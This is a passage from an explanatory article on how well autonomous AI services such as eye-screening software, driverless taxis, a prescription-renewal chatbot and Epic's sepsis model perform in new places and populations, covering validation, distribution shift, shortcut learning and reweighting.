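# How well autonomous AI services work in new places and with new populations

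## What does it mean for an AI service to work in a new setting?

An autonomous AI service is an AI system that completes a task for users without a person deciding each case. Such services now screen eyes for disease, drive taxis, renew prescriptions, tutor pupils and do office work. Developers built each one from particular data and tested it in particular places on particular people. When a company offers it in another city, clinic or country, the earlier results may not carry over. Whether the service works there also depends a good deal on what "works" means.

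The clearest distinction between autonomy and assistance comes from medicine. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide for classifying medical AI, has three categories: assistive, augmentative and autonomous. An assistive tool picks out relevant data and an augmentative one analyses or measures it, but with both, a clinician must interpret the output and write the report. An autonomous tool interprets the data and produces a clinical conclusion with no clinician involved at the time. These definitions date from before May 2026, when the association's panel revised them to make the boundaries clearer.

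An early example is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed onto the market in April 2018 as the first device to use AI to detect diabetes-related eye problems. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. A clinic worker takes two photographs of each eye, and software on a remote server analyses them. According to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), the result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months.

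In a driverless taxi, such as those the American company Waymo runs, software does all the driving and nobody sits at the wheel. Utah's prescription agent, a chatbot from the company Doctronic, is newer and has taken residents' renewal requests since January 2026. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medicines and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then either sends the renewal to a local pharmacy or passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. As of July 2026, doctors still reviewed every order, so the service was not yet fully autonomous.

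### Who supplies it, who uses it, and where

The supplier is the organisation that builds a service and vouches for it. The deployer is the clinic, city, school or firm that uses it. European law makes much the same distinction but calls the supplier a "provider", according to a table of definitions from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The setting is the place, equipment, rules and working routine in which the service runs. The population is the people or cases the service deals with there.

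IDx-DR's supplier and deployer are different companies. The supplier, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore and has announced its installation in nine patient centres in Alabama. The deployer is Labcorp, the laboratory company that runs those centres. The setting is the nine centres with their cameras, staff and internet connections, and the population is the people with diabetes who walk in. Waymo and Doctronic, by contrast, run their own services, so each is both supplier and deployer.

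Setting and population can change separately. A clinic may replace its camera while serving the same patients, or a different group of people may move into the neighbourhood while the clinic's equipment stays the same.

### Scope of operation

Every supplier limits the conditions in which its service may run, and the conditions it allows are the service's scope of operation. For cars, the usual term is operational design domain. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) gives the standard definition, which is the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system, including limits on place, time of day and surroundings. Medical regulators use the term "intended use". The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 3* uses "intended purpose", which includes "the specific context and conditions of use".

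Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed with Californian regulators in August, covers all types of road, all speed limits, all hours of the day, and rain and fog, within a mapped area. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. The prescription agent's scope is narrower. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days of medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed. It excludes new prescriptions, controlled drugs and changes to treatment. Within those limits, the agent may handle 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

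A scope is of little use if nobody notices when the service leaves it. Under safety guidance from the University of York, a self-driving vehicle should operate safely within its defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a "minimum risk condition". Waymo designs its cars to do the latter. Eye-screening software can enforce only part of its scope. IDx-DR, for example, withholds a result if the photographs are too poor. But the FDA also advised against using it in pregnancy, when retinopathy can progress very rapidly, according to the agency's announcement in Drug Discovery and Development. The software receives photographs but no medical history, so the clinic has to ask patients whether they are pregnant.

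Working in a new place within a service's scope differs from working outside that scope. Waymo opened driverless rides in Denver in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, the city gets about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, previously the coldest city on Waymo's list, gets under five. On a dry day in Denver, the taxi is inside its scope in an unfamiliar city, and the question is whether it drives as well as it did in Phoenix. If the snow limit from the Californian filing also applies in Denver, the same car is outside its scope after a blizzard. It then has to recognise the conditions and stop safely, and how well it would drive no longer matters much.

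A service can also fall outside its scope in the same location if the equipment changes. EyeArt, another eye-screening system, had clearance for two Canon cameras. To add a third, the Topcon NW400, its supplier ran a new study at six sites that had contributed no data to the system's development, and FDA (2023) cleared the change. Before that, a clinic that used EyeArt with the Topcon would have been outside the scope, even if its patients, staff and software had stayed the same.

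A group of patients can fall within a service's scope even when there is little evidence that the service works for them. EyeArt's scope covers adults of any ancestry who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Of the 171 people in the new study's accuracy analysis, 147 were White and one was Asian. A clinic with mostly Asian American patients is therefore within the scope, but the study provides almost no evidence of how accurate EyeArt would be for most of them.

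### Counting the errors

Two rates describe most of how well a service sorts people into cases and non-cases. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy bad enough to need a specialist.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 87 | 90 | 177 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 810 | 823 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 87 of 100, or 87%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. These invented figures are close to IDx-DR's results in its main trial, 87.4% and 89.5%, according to the FDA decision summary on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page. A supplier can usually raise one rate by letting the other fall. If the software flags an eye on weaker signs of disease, it catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

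Clinics often care more about the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. In the table it is 87 out of 177, or 49%, so about half of the people the clinic sends to a specialist don't need one. This number depends on the population as well as the software. If there were 200 true cases among the 1,000 people and both rates stayed the same, the system would flag 174 true cases and 80 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 69%.

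### The model and the whole service

Sensitivity and specificity usually measure the model's performance, and usually only on the cases where it returned an answer. In the IDx-DR trial, 892 people completed all the procedures. The experts who provided the correct answers could not grade the images for 40 of them, and IDx-DR gave no usable result for another 33. The 87.4% figure covers only the remaining 819 people.

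The trial tested more than the software. The people taking the photographs had never done eye imaging before and had a single four-hour training session, which is roughly what an ordinary clinic could manage. The EyeArt figures show that clinic procedure can also affect how often the software produces a result. About 90% of participants got a result with undilated pupils, and about 99% did once staff used drops to widen the pupils where necessary. The FDA summary also includes a worst-case calculation that counts every eye the software could not analyse as an error. This lowers sensitivity for the Topcon camera from 94.4% to 91.9%. The gap is small, but it may be larger outside a study, where staff may not have drops available and don't know they are being observed.

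Accuracy figures don't cover the further steps that come after the result. Suppose 100 people in a district have the disease and staff get usable photographs of 90. With a sensitivity of 87%, the software flags 78 of them. If only half of those go to the specialist, 39 of the original 100 get seen. The service has then missed most of the people it was for, even though the model is as accurate as it was in the trial. These numbers are made up, and the problem is that the real ones vary a great deal between places. The prescription agent also depends on its surroundings. However good the software is, it may renew a medicine that has become dangerous if the patient forgets to mention a new symptom.

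### The ladder of evidence

Health Education England, then the training body of the English health service, set out five stages of evidence for medical AI that can help people judge in advance whether a service will work in a new setting. The stages fit other AI services reasonably well.

The first stage is internal validation, in which the developer trains the model on part of its own data and tests it on the rest. A good score shows that the model has learned something more general than its training examples, but it shows very little about how the model will work in other places, since both parts of the data usually come from the same hospitals and machines. Many models that do well at this stage do significantly worse at the next.

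That next stage, external validation, means testing the finished system on data from a place or group that its developers did not use to build it. Health Education England describes it as a test of whether performance generalises. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that a pass supports a narrower claim, about one population in one facility during one period. It also argues that researchers often choose the outside data because it is available rather than because it resembles data from the intended users. Its main example is a model from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported a score of 0.73 to 0.83, based on three health systems. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Later studies elsewhere found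 scores of 0.60 to 0.64.

Youssef and colleagues emphasize local validation, which means testing the system at the site where it will run, before use and again at intervals. One method is "silent mode", in which the system records its answers on real cases, nobody acts on them, and staff compare them with what turned out to be true. They argue that a hospital shouldn't skip this just because its patients seem to resemble those in an earlier study, since there is no validated way to measure how similar two populations are, and two hospitals with similar patients can have very different equipment and routines. The argument is strongest for models like Epic's, whose inputs may reflect how a hospital delivers care as well as the patient's condition. It is somewhat weaker for models that read retinal photographs, although the camera is local equipment too. Similarly, Waymo describes its technology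 as "highly transferable to new environments" but still completes a validation process before driverless operation in each new area. Local validation usually has to rely on small samples, since a single clinic may see only a handful of severe cases in a year.

A trial of outcomes tests whether people end up better off with the service than without it. This is a stricter test than checking that the service works in real clinics. The IDx-DR trial took place in ten primary care sites, but it measured agreement with expert graders, not how many people kept their sight. Health Education England noted that, as of April 2023, British rules did not require any study in live clinical use before approval of medical software, and that few products under consideration had been through one. Companies objected to the cost and the delay. Even a good trial provides evidence only about the conditions it tested.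 *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, treats a single study as evidence about "a specific configuration", meaning a particular version of the system, group of users, task and organisation.

Monitoring in use is the last stage, and the only one that follows the actual service with its actual users over time. It can also reach a scale that no trial can. Waymo has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than for human drivers. But the first users bear the risk while the data accumulates. Monitoring also works only where failures come to light. A crash is hard to miss, but when eye-screening software wrongly clears a patient, the clinic may learn of it years later or never, unless someone re-examines a sample of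 the people it cleared.

### Three things "does it generalise?" can mean

People who ask whether a service generalises often want to know whether its average performance holds up, such as whether sensitivity is still about 87% in the new town or the crash rate is still as low in the new city. For a screening tool, a few hundred well-chosen cases can be enough to estimate this fairly well. The IDx-DR trial had 198 people with the disease, and its 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) was 81.9% to 92.9%.

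The service may also not work equally well for every group, and a good average can hide poor performance in one of them. If 900 of 1,000 true cases come from a group in which the software catches 90%, and the other 100 come from a group in which it catches 60%, it catches 87% overall. In a town where each group accounts for half of the true cases, it would catch only 75%, even though its performance in each group is the same. To find the weak group beforehand, the supplier needs enough people from that group in the study, and one Asian participant in 171 is too few to estimate how well the software works for Asian people.

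A trial can easily miss rare, serious failures, such as a taxi hitting a pedestrian or a prescription renewal putting someone in hospital. If a service fails badly once in 10,000 uses, a trial with 819 participants has a 92% chance of seeing no such failure, and its results would then look the same as if the true rate were zero. Severe disease is less rare, but estimates of how well a service detects it can still depend on a few cases. In the new EyeArt study, sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 96.8%, or 30 of 31 eyes, and one more missed eye would have lowered it to 93.5%. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles in five areas, which provides some evidence about injury crashes there. It is weaker evidence about a sixth city in its first month, when the cars have driven very little there.

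## Why does performance change when a service moves?

A service that moves to a new clinic or city usually runs the same software. If it makes more mistakes there, the cause lies in the cases it receives, or in how people record them and act on the results. Statisticians describe the possibilities with two variables. X is the input to the system, such as a retinal photograph, a set of blood results or the view from a taxi's cameras. Y is the correct answer, such as whether the patient has the disease or the taxi should brake. The joint distribution, P(X,Y), gives the probability of every combination of input and answer in one setting. A distribution shift occurs when P(X,Y) in the new setting differs from P(X,Y) in the home setting, where developers built and tested the system.

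The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the chance of each answer for a given input. P(Y) is how common true cases are, and P(X|Y) describes what cases and non-cases look like. A move usually changes several of these at once, but they are easier to understand separately.

### A different mix of inputs

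Sometimes only P(X) changes, so the new setting has a different mix of inputs but each input still calls for the same answer. In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) examined models on four tasks that involve predicting which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. They scored each model by its AUC, the same ranking measure that Epic used for its sepsis model (0.5 is guessing). On all four tasks, the score was lowest for the oldest third of patients in every valid run, and the average gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.065 to 0.084. A hospital with older patients would probably get worse results from the same model, even if each of its patients had the same prospects as a matching patient at the original hospital. Analysts can allow for this by reweighting the old results to fit the new mix.

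### More or fewer true cases

A change in P(Y) makes true cases more or less common. If cases and non-cases each look the same as before, sensitivity and specificity stay put, but the positive predictive value (PPV) changes, as in the earlier screening example. With p for the share of people who have the disease, the general formula is:

PPV = sens × p / (sens × p + (1 − spec) × (1 − p))

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Suppose a system's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. If 10 people in 100 have the disease, the system flags 9 of them and also 9 of the 90 healthy people, so the PPV is 50%. If the system moves to a population where only 2 in 100 have the disease, it flags 1.8 true cases and 9.8 healthy people on average. The PPV drops to about 16%, which means about five in six flags are false, even though sensitivity and specificity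 have not changed.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. The researchers trained a neural network on Mount Sinai's X-rays and set a cutoff at each site that caught at least 95% of its cases. The PPV was 48% at Mount Sinai, 1.4% at NIH and 1.1% in Indiana. Specificity also fell, from 43% at Mount Sinai to 18% at NIH, but most of the drop in PPV came from the lower frequency of pneumonia. If specificity had stayed at 43%, the formula would still give a PPV of only about 2% at NIH.

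When a disease is rare, nearly everyone tested doesn't have it, so the PPV depends heavily on specificity. In the 2% example, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% lowers the PPV from about 16% to 14%, while the same fall in specificity lowers it to about 8%. Specificity often drops the most when radiology models are applied to outside data, according to *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology* (Navarro-Ballester, 2026), a perspective article that draws on earlier reviews.

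### The same input, a different answer

P(Y|X) changes when the same input requires a different answer. For example, a self-driving taxi should keep right in Phoenix but left in London, however accurately it detects the road.

Medical examples are less obvious and can occur within a single institution. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compares patients with and without sepsis in nine services of one institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis, but only 37.7% did in intensive care, probably because most patients there have abnormal results whether or not they have sepsis. White-cell counts, a routine sign of infection, did not separate the two groups in some services, and lactate was the only variable with a consistent link in all nine. Statistical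 significance also depends on how many patients each service had, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how much the relation changes.

### Measurement and use

Two hospitals can record identical patients differently, and this can change how well a model works. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, cannot give a reliable score in the first hour of care without a complete blood count. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four American health systems and had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count came back. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30.1% at the University of Michigan. Whether the model has enough data to score a patient depends on how fast the hospital draws and analyses blood, which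 is unrelated to how ill the patient is.

The recorded answers can be wrong too. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of using health care spending to measure people's need for care. People with poor access may spend little even when they are very ill. A model that predicts spending well could therefore look accurate in a region with good access but badly underestimate need in a region without it.

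A service's results also depend on how the people around it work. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, all signs that someone already suspected sepsis.

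The model used antibiotics as an input, so a good part of its apparent skill probably reflected what doctors had already noticed. Its performance at another hospital would depend on how early doctors there order them. Higher scores would also be of little use, because a doctor who has just ordered antibiotics does not need an alert.

### Shortcuts

Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the answer, including patterns that have nothing to do with the disease. Researchers call reliance on these unrelated patterns shortcut learning, and the chest X-ray study shows how it works.

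Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, trained a network on some of them and tested it on the rest. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on the pooled test set, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The researchers also tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one. This rule had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set because pneumonia was nearly 30 times as common at Mount Sinai.

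A network could easily learn this rule, since X-rays contain clues to where they were taken. A separate network that the team trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right. But most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source, perhaps because of differences in image processing or compression, so covering the tokens would not have solved the problem.

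To test whether the network was exploiting the difference between hospitals, the researchers built new datasets with 10,000 patients from each and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% had it at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The total number of cases was the same, so this is strong evidence that the imbalance inflated the score at the original two hospitals.

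It is less clear how much the shortcut harmed performance in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide. The original pooled network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its results within either home hospital. Most of the apparent drop from 0.931 arose because that home score overstated how well the network could detect pneumonia.

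A shortcut can also fail even if the service doesn't move. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used scanners from different makers, and the emergency images were archived with their colours inverted. A network correctly identified which of the two departments every image came from, but the researchers noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand. If a model had based its predictions on the scanner, a new scanner could make them less accurate.

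Other shortcuts work at every site but are still useless for diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A model that relies on the tube may pass tests in many hospitals but miss newly arrived patients who have no tube yet. External validation would not catch this if most of the test images also came from treated patients.

### Models that tie at home and differ elsewhere

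D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that shortcuts explain only some of the failures. In what they call structural failure, the shortcut gives the best results in the original setting. Their example is a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. A model that ignored the ink would have scored worse on test data from that setting, so retraining on the same data should produce the same fault every time.

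Underspecification is a different problem. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on unseen home data. In the paper's notation, a model f has an expected loss on the home distribution P:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer and E is the average over cases drawn from P. Many models can come close to the lowest possible loss. Some may rely on signs of the disease and others on coincidental patterns in the home data, but their scores on the home test won't show which is which. Similarly, x = 5, y = 5 and x = 9, y = 1 both solve x + y = 10, and checking the sum more carefully will never show which pair is right.

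The researchers tested for underspecification by retraining models while changing only arbitrary details, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the starting point of training. They did this for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health-record systems, and found underspecification in all of them. The retrained models performed about equally well in their original setting but differed from one another on stress tests, which check performance on particular groups or under deliberately altered conditions, such as images from another instrument. This variation is important evidence because all the models should have got worse in much the same way if the new conditions had simply been harder or the original data had contained a single easy shortcut.

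This creates a problem for suppliers that update their software. Suppose a hospital tests a model on its own patients with good results, and the supplier then retrains the model and confirms that its score in the original setting is unchanged. The new model may still behave differently at that hospital. D'Amour and colleagues also conclude that when several models score equally well in the original setting, choosing the one that relies on sound evidence need not reduce accuracy there, although identifying that model requires extra tests.

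### A limit on error in a new setting

It would be convenient to calculate from home data how badly a model could do elsewhere. In 2010, the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known result of this kind. For any model h in a given family of models that answer yes or no:

error_new(h) ≤ error_home(h) + ½d + λ

The error is the share of cases that the model gets wrong. The term ½d measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings, relative to that family of models. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of models in the family, between how often the two models disagree at home and how often they disagree in the new setting. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, home plus new, that any single model in the family could achieve. It is large when the same input has different correct answers in the two places, because then no single model can do well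 in both.

The supplier knows the home error, but the other terms are harder to use. Estimating d requires only inputs from the new setting, without correct answers, but d tends to be very large for flexible models. For example, one X-ray network could flag every NIH image and no Mount Sinai image, while another flags nothing. They would disagree on more than 99.9% of NIH images and almost no Mount Sinai images, so ½d is at least 0.999. The bound then guarantees only that the error will be below roughly 100%, which is true of any model. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the new setting, and anyone who has enough of those can test the model directly.

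The bound is also a worst case, and actual performance may be far better. It is mainly useful for showing what a comparison of inputs can miss. Two clinics may have photographs that look exactly alike, but if their correct answers differ, λ can be large, and comparing the photographs will not reveal it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It was a fairly simple statistical model that added up weighted pieces of information from the patient's record.

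In 2021, a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. (Youssef and colleagues put the lower end of Epic's range at 0.73.) The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. At the same cutoff, it caught 33% of sepsis cases.

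Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic identified it from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the federal health agencies. Singh said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong and attributed the disagreement to these differences in definition and timing. The gap between the claimed and measured accuracy therefore reflects both a new hospital and a new definition, and the study cannot show how much each contributed. Epic also objected that the researchers had picked a low cutoff for alerts, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A low cutoff could account for some of the false alarms but not for the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC takes every possible cutoff into account.

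Later tests found similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined 11 sets of results in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and got an average AUC of 0.65. Nine of those sets came from one study of nine hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. That range is better evidence that location matters than the gap between Epic's and Michigan's results, because one team produced all nine figures. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

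Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, learns from a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and lets each hospital tune it on local records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters, and it beat the first version at all four health systems. On the same patients, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. To check whether the scores merely reflected doctors' suspicions, the researchers counted only those from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The second version did much better than the first on this test, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. All four systems had tuned the model first, so the results don't show how it would perform without tuning.

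| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that cutoff | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that cutoff | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

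The differences between sites remain large. Michigan had a lower PPV than MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, even though sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan, which by itself should have made its PPV higher. Michigan's was lower because the model raised false alarms for 17% of its patients without sepsis, compared with only 4% of MetroHealth's. The cutoffs also differ so much that copying one from another hospital would be risky. With Emory's cutoff of 37, Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. As of August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version of the model, and more than 100 still used the first version.

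### Scores that held and scores that fell

Sepsis models may be an unusually bad case, and Auto-MD-bench allows a comparison with models for other conditions. Zhou and colleagues gave 15 medical tasks to four AI agents that write and train prediction models on their own. Five of the tasks tested the finished models on patients from another hospital, period or study. The researchers compared each of these results with the score on a matching task without such a change, and also trained their own simple models for reference.

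For predicting deaths in intensive care, the move made almost no difference. Models trained without data from the test hospitals kept 99% to 100% of the score. One agent, Codex, had an AUC of 0.877 with those hospitals in its training data and 0.875 without them. For predicting deaths from breast cancer, models trained on patients diagnosed in 2010 to 2013 kept 97% to 103% of the score on patients diagnosed in 2014 and 2015. For predicting sepsis at a new hospital, the agents' models kept only 41% to 63%. The simple models kept 52%, so the agents' methods were probably not the main cause of the drop.

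Some of the sepsis drop may come from how the researchers set up the comparison. For the other two tasks, the test patients were the same with and without the move. For sepsis, the home test mixed patients from hospitals A and B, while the new-hospital test used only patients from B, who may be harder to predict. The scoring differed as well. The death models were scored on ranking patients or their survival times, while the sepsis models had to raise an alarm at the right hour and lost points for false or missed alarms. Raising an alarm requires a cutoff, and one that works well at hospital A may work badly at B, as results from Epic's four sites suggest. Part of the loss could come from badly timed or badly placed alarms, even where the model still ranked patients fairly well. Adding 500 labelled patients from hospital B to the training data helped the simple models, but they still kept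 only 65% of the home score.

### Why sepsis travels badly

Hospitals often disagree about which patients have sepsis, because no single test settles it and the standard definitions differ. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, and compared its scores for the same 198,494 encounters with three common definitions. Depending on the definition, 1.2% to 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The spread in AUC is nearly as wide as the one between Wong and colleagues' four health systems. Two hospitals that define sepsis differently could therefore report quite different accuracy for the same model even if it performs equally well at both.

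The definitions also depend on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if a clinician had ordered a culture of body fluid and given antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would not count as a case. If doctors at one hospital order cultures more readily than doctors at another, the first hospital will record more sepsis, and record it earlier, even if the patients are identical. The inputs also depend on doctors, since a laboratory result exists only if someone ordered the test. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC under the clinical definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

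Performance also depends on where sepsis begins. Some patients arrive with it and others develop it during their stay, when they may already be seriously ill from something else. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. This fits the results at Michigan and Oregon, the large referral hospitals in the table, where fewer cases began in the emergency department and the model did worse. The task therefore becomes harder when a model moves from a community hospital to a referral hospital, even though it is still predicting sepsis.

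Diabetic retinopathy should cause fewer of these problems. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, it is a clinically defined condition with visible signs in the retina, so a photograph shows the disease itself, whether or not a doctor suspected it. But experts still disagree about how to grade some images, and picture quality and patients vary from clinic to clinic.

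## How much do past results say about a new place?

How well a supplier's past results predict a service's performance in a new place depends on what differs there. Sometimes the only difference is how often each kind of situation occurs, and then a short calculation can predict how often the service will fail.

### The same situations in a different mix

Suppose the supplier divides everything the service does into kinds of situation. Let w_k be the share of kind k and f_k the failure rate within it. The overall failure rate is then:

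F = Σ w_k × f_k

A hypothetical driverless car fails once per million miles on motorways and 50 times per million miles on crowded city streets. In its home region, 99% of its miles are on motorways and the rest are on city streets, so it fails 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 ≈ 1.5 times per million miles. In a new region where city streets make up 10% of its miles, it fails 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 50 = 5.9 times per million miles. Its overall failure rate is about four times as high, although its failure rate on each kind of road is unchanged.

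Reliability engineers call the set of shares an operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that a reliability figure is only meaningful for a particular profile, since one user may keep running into a fault that another never meets. It cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. Moving a service to a new place can make a rare fault common. If the situation that triggers a 5,000-year fault is a thousand times as common there, the fault will appear every five years.

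*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same weighted sum to chatbots. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading test in the evaluation and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's tasks resemble the first test and 20% the second, the model should succeed on about 84% of them. With the shares reversed, it should succeed on about 62%. The relative gap is larger for a run of tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is 17% with the first mix and below 1% with the second. These mixes are made up, and a supplier would have to measure the real ones.

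### When reweighting works

The calculation is valid for a new place only if the failure rate within each kind of situation stays the same and the service has already encountered every kind that occurs there. If both conditions hold, the supplier needs only the new share of each kind, which it can often get from traffic counts or patient records before the service starts.

Suppose drivers in the new region merge more aggressively, so the car fails four times per million miles on motorways instead of once. The true overall rate is now 0.90 × 4 + 0.10 × 50 = 8.6 per million miles. The supplier, still using the old motorway rate, predicts 5.9 and can't detect the mistake from the calculation.

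Past results can't provide a failure rate for a new kind of situation. Suppose motorways make up 88% of miles in the new region and another 2% run alongside trams, which the car has never encountered. The overall rate is 5.88 + 0.02 × f failures per million miles, where f is the unknown rate near trams. That is about 6.9 if f is 50 and about 25.9 if f is 1,000. More driving at home would not narrow this range.

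How well past results carry over also depends on how finely the supplier divides up situations. The failure rate for a broad kind, such as "city streets", can change because the new city has more rain or narrower lanes. Rates for narrow kinds, such as "left turns across a cycle lane in the rain", are more likely to carry over, but the supplier will have few past cases of each and none of some. Results can also vary widely within a single kind of task. Zhao cites experiments in which the accuracy of one language model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A new group of users could therefore get quite different results on the same tasks just because they format their requests differently.

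The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a more general method, called transportability. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what and marks every factor that may differ between the two places. Mathematical rules then determine whether the analyst can calculate the result for the new place from the old results and any new measurements taken there. If two clinics differ only in their patients' ages, the analyst can use the weighted sum above, with the new clinic's age mix as the weights. If the clinics also use different cameras, the photographs differ too, and the analyst needs some from the new camera. The method depends on the diagram being right, and an analyst who forgets to mark the camera cannot discover the mistake from the old clinic's data.

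### Sorting patients by similarity

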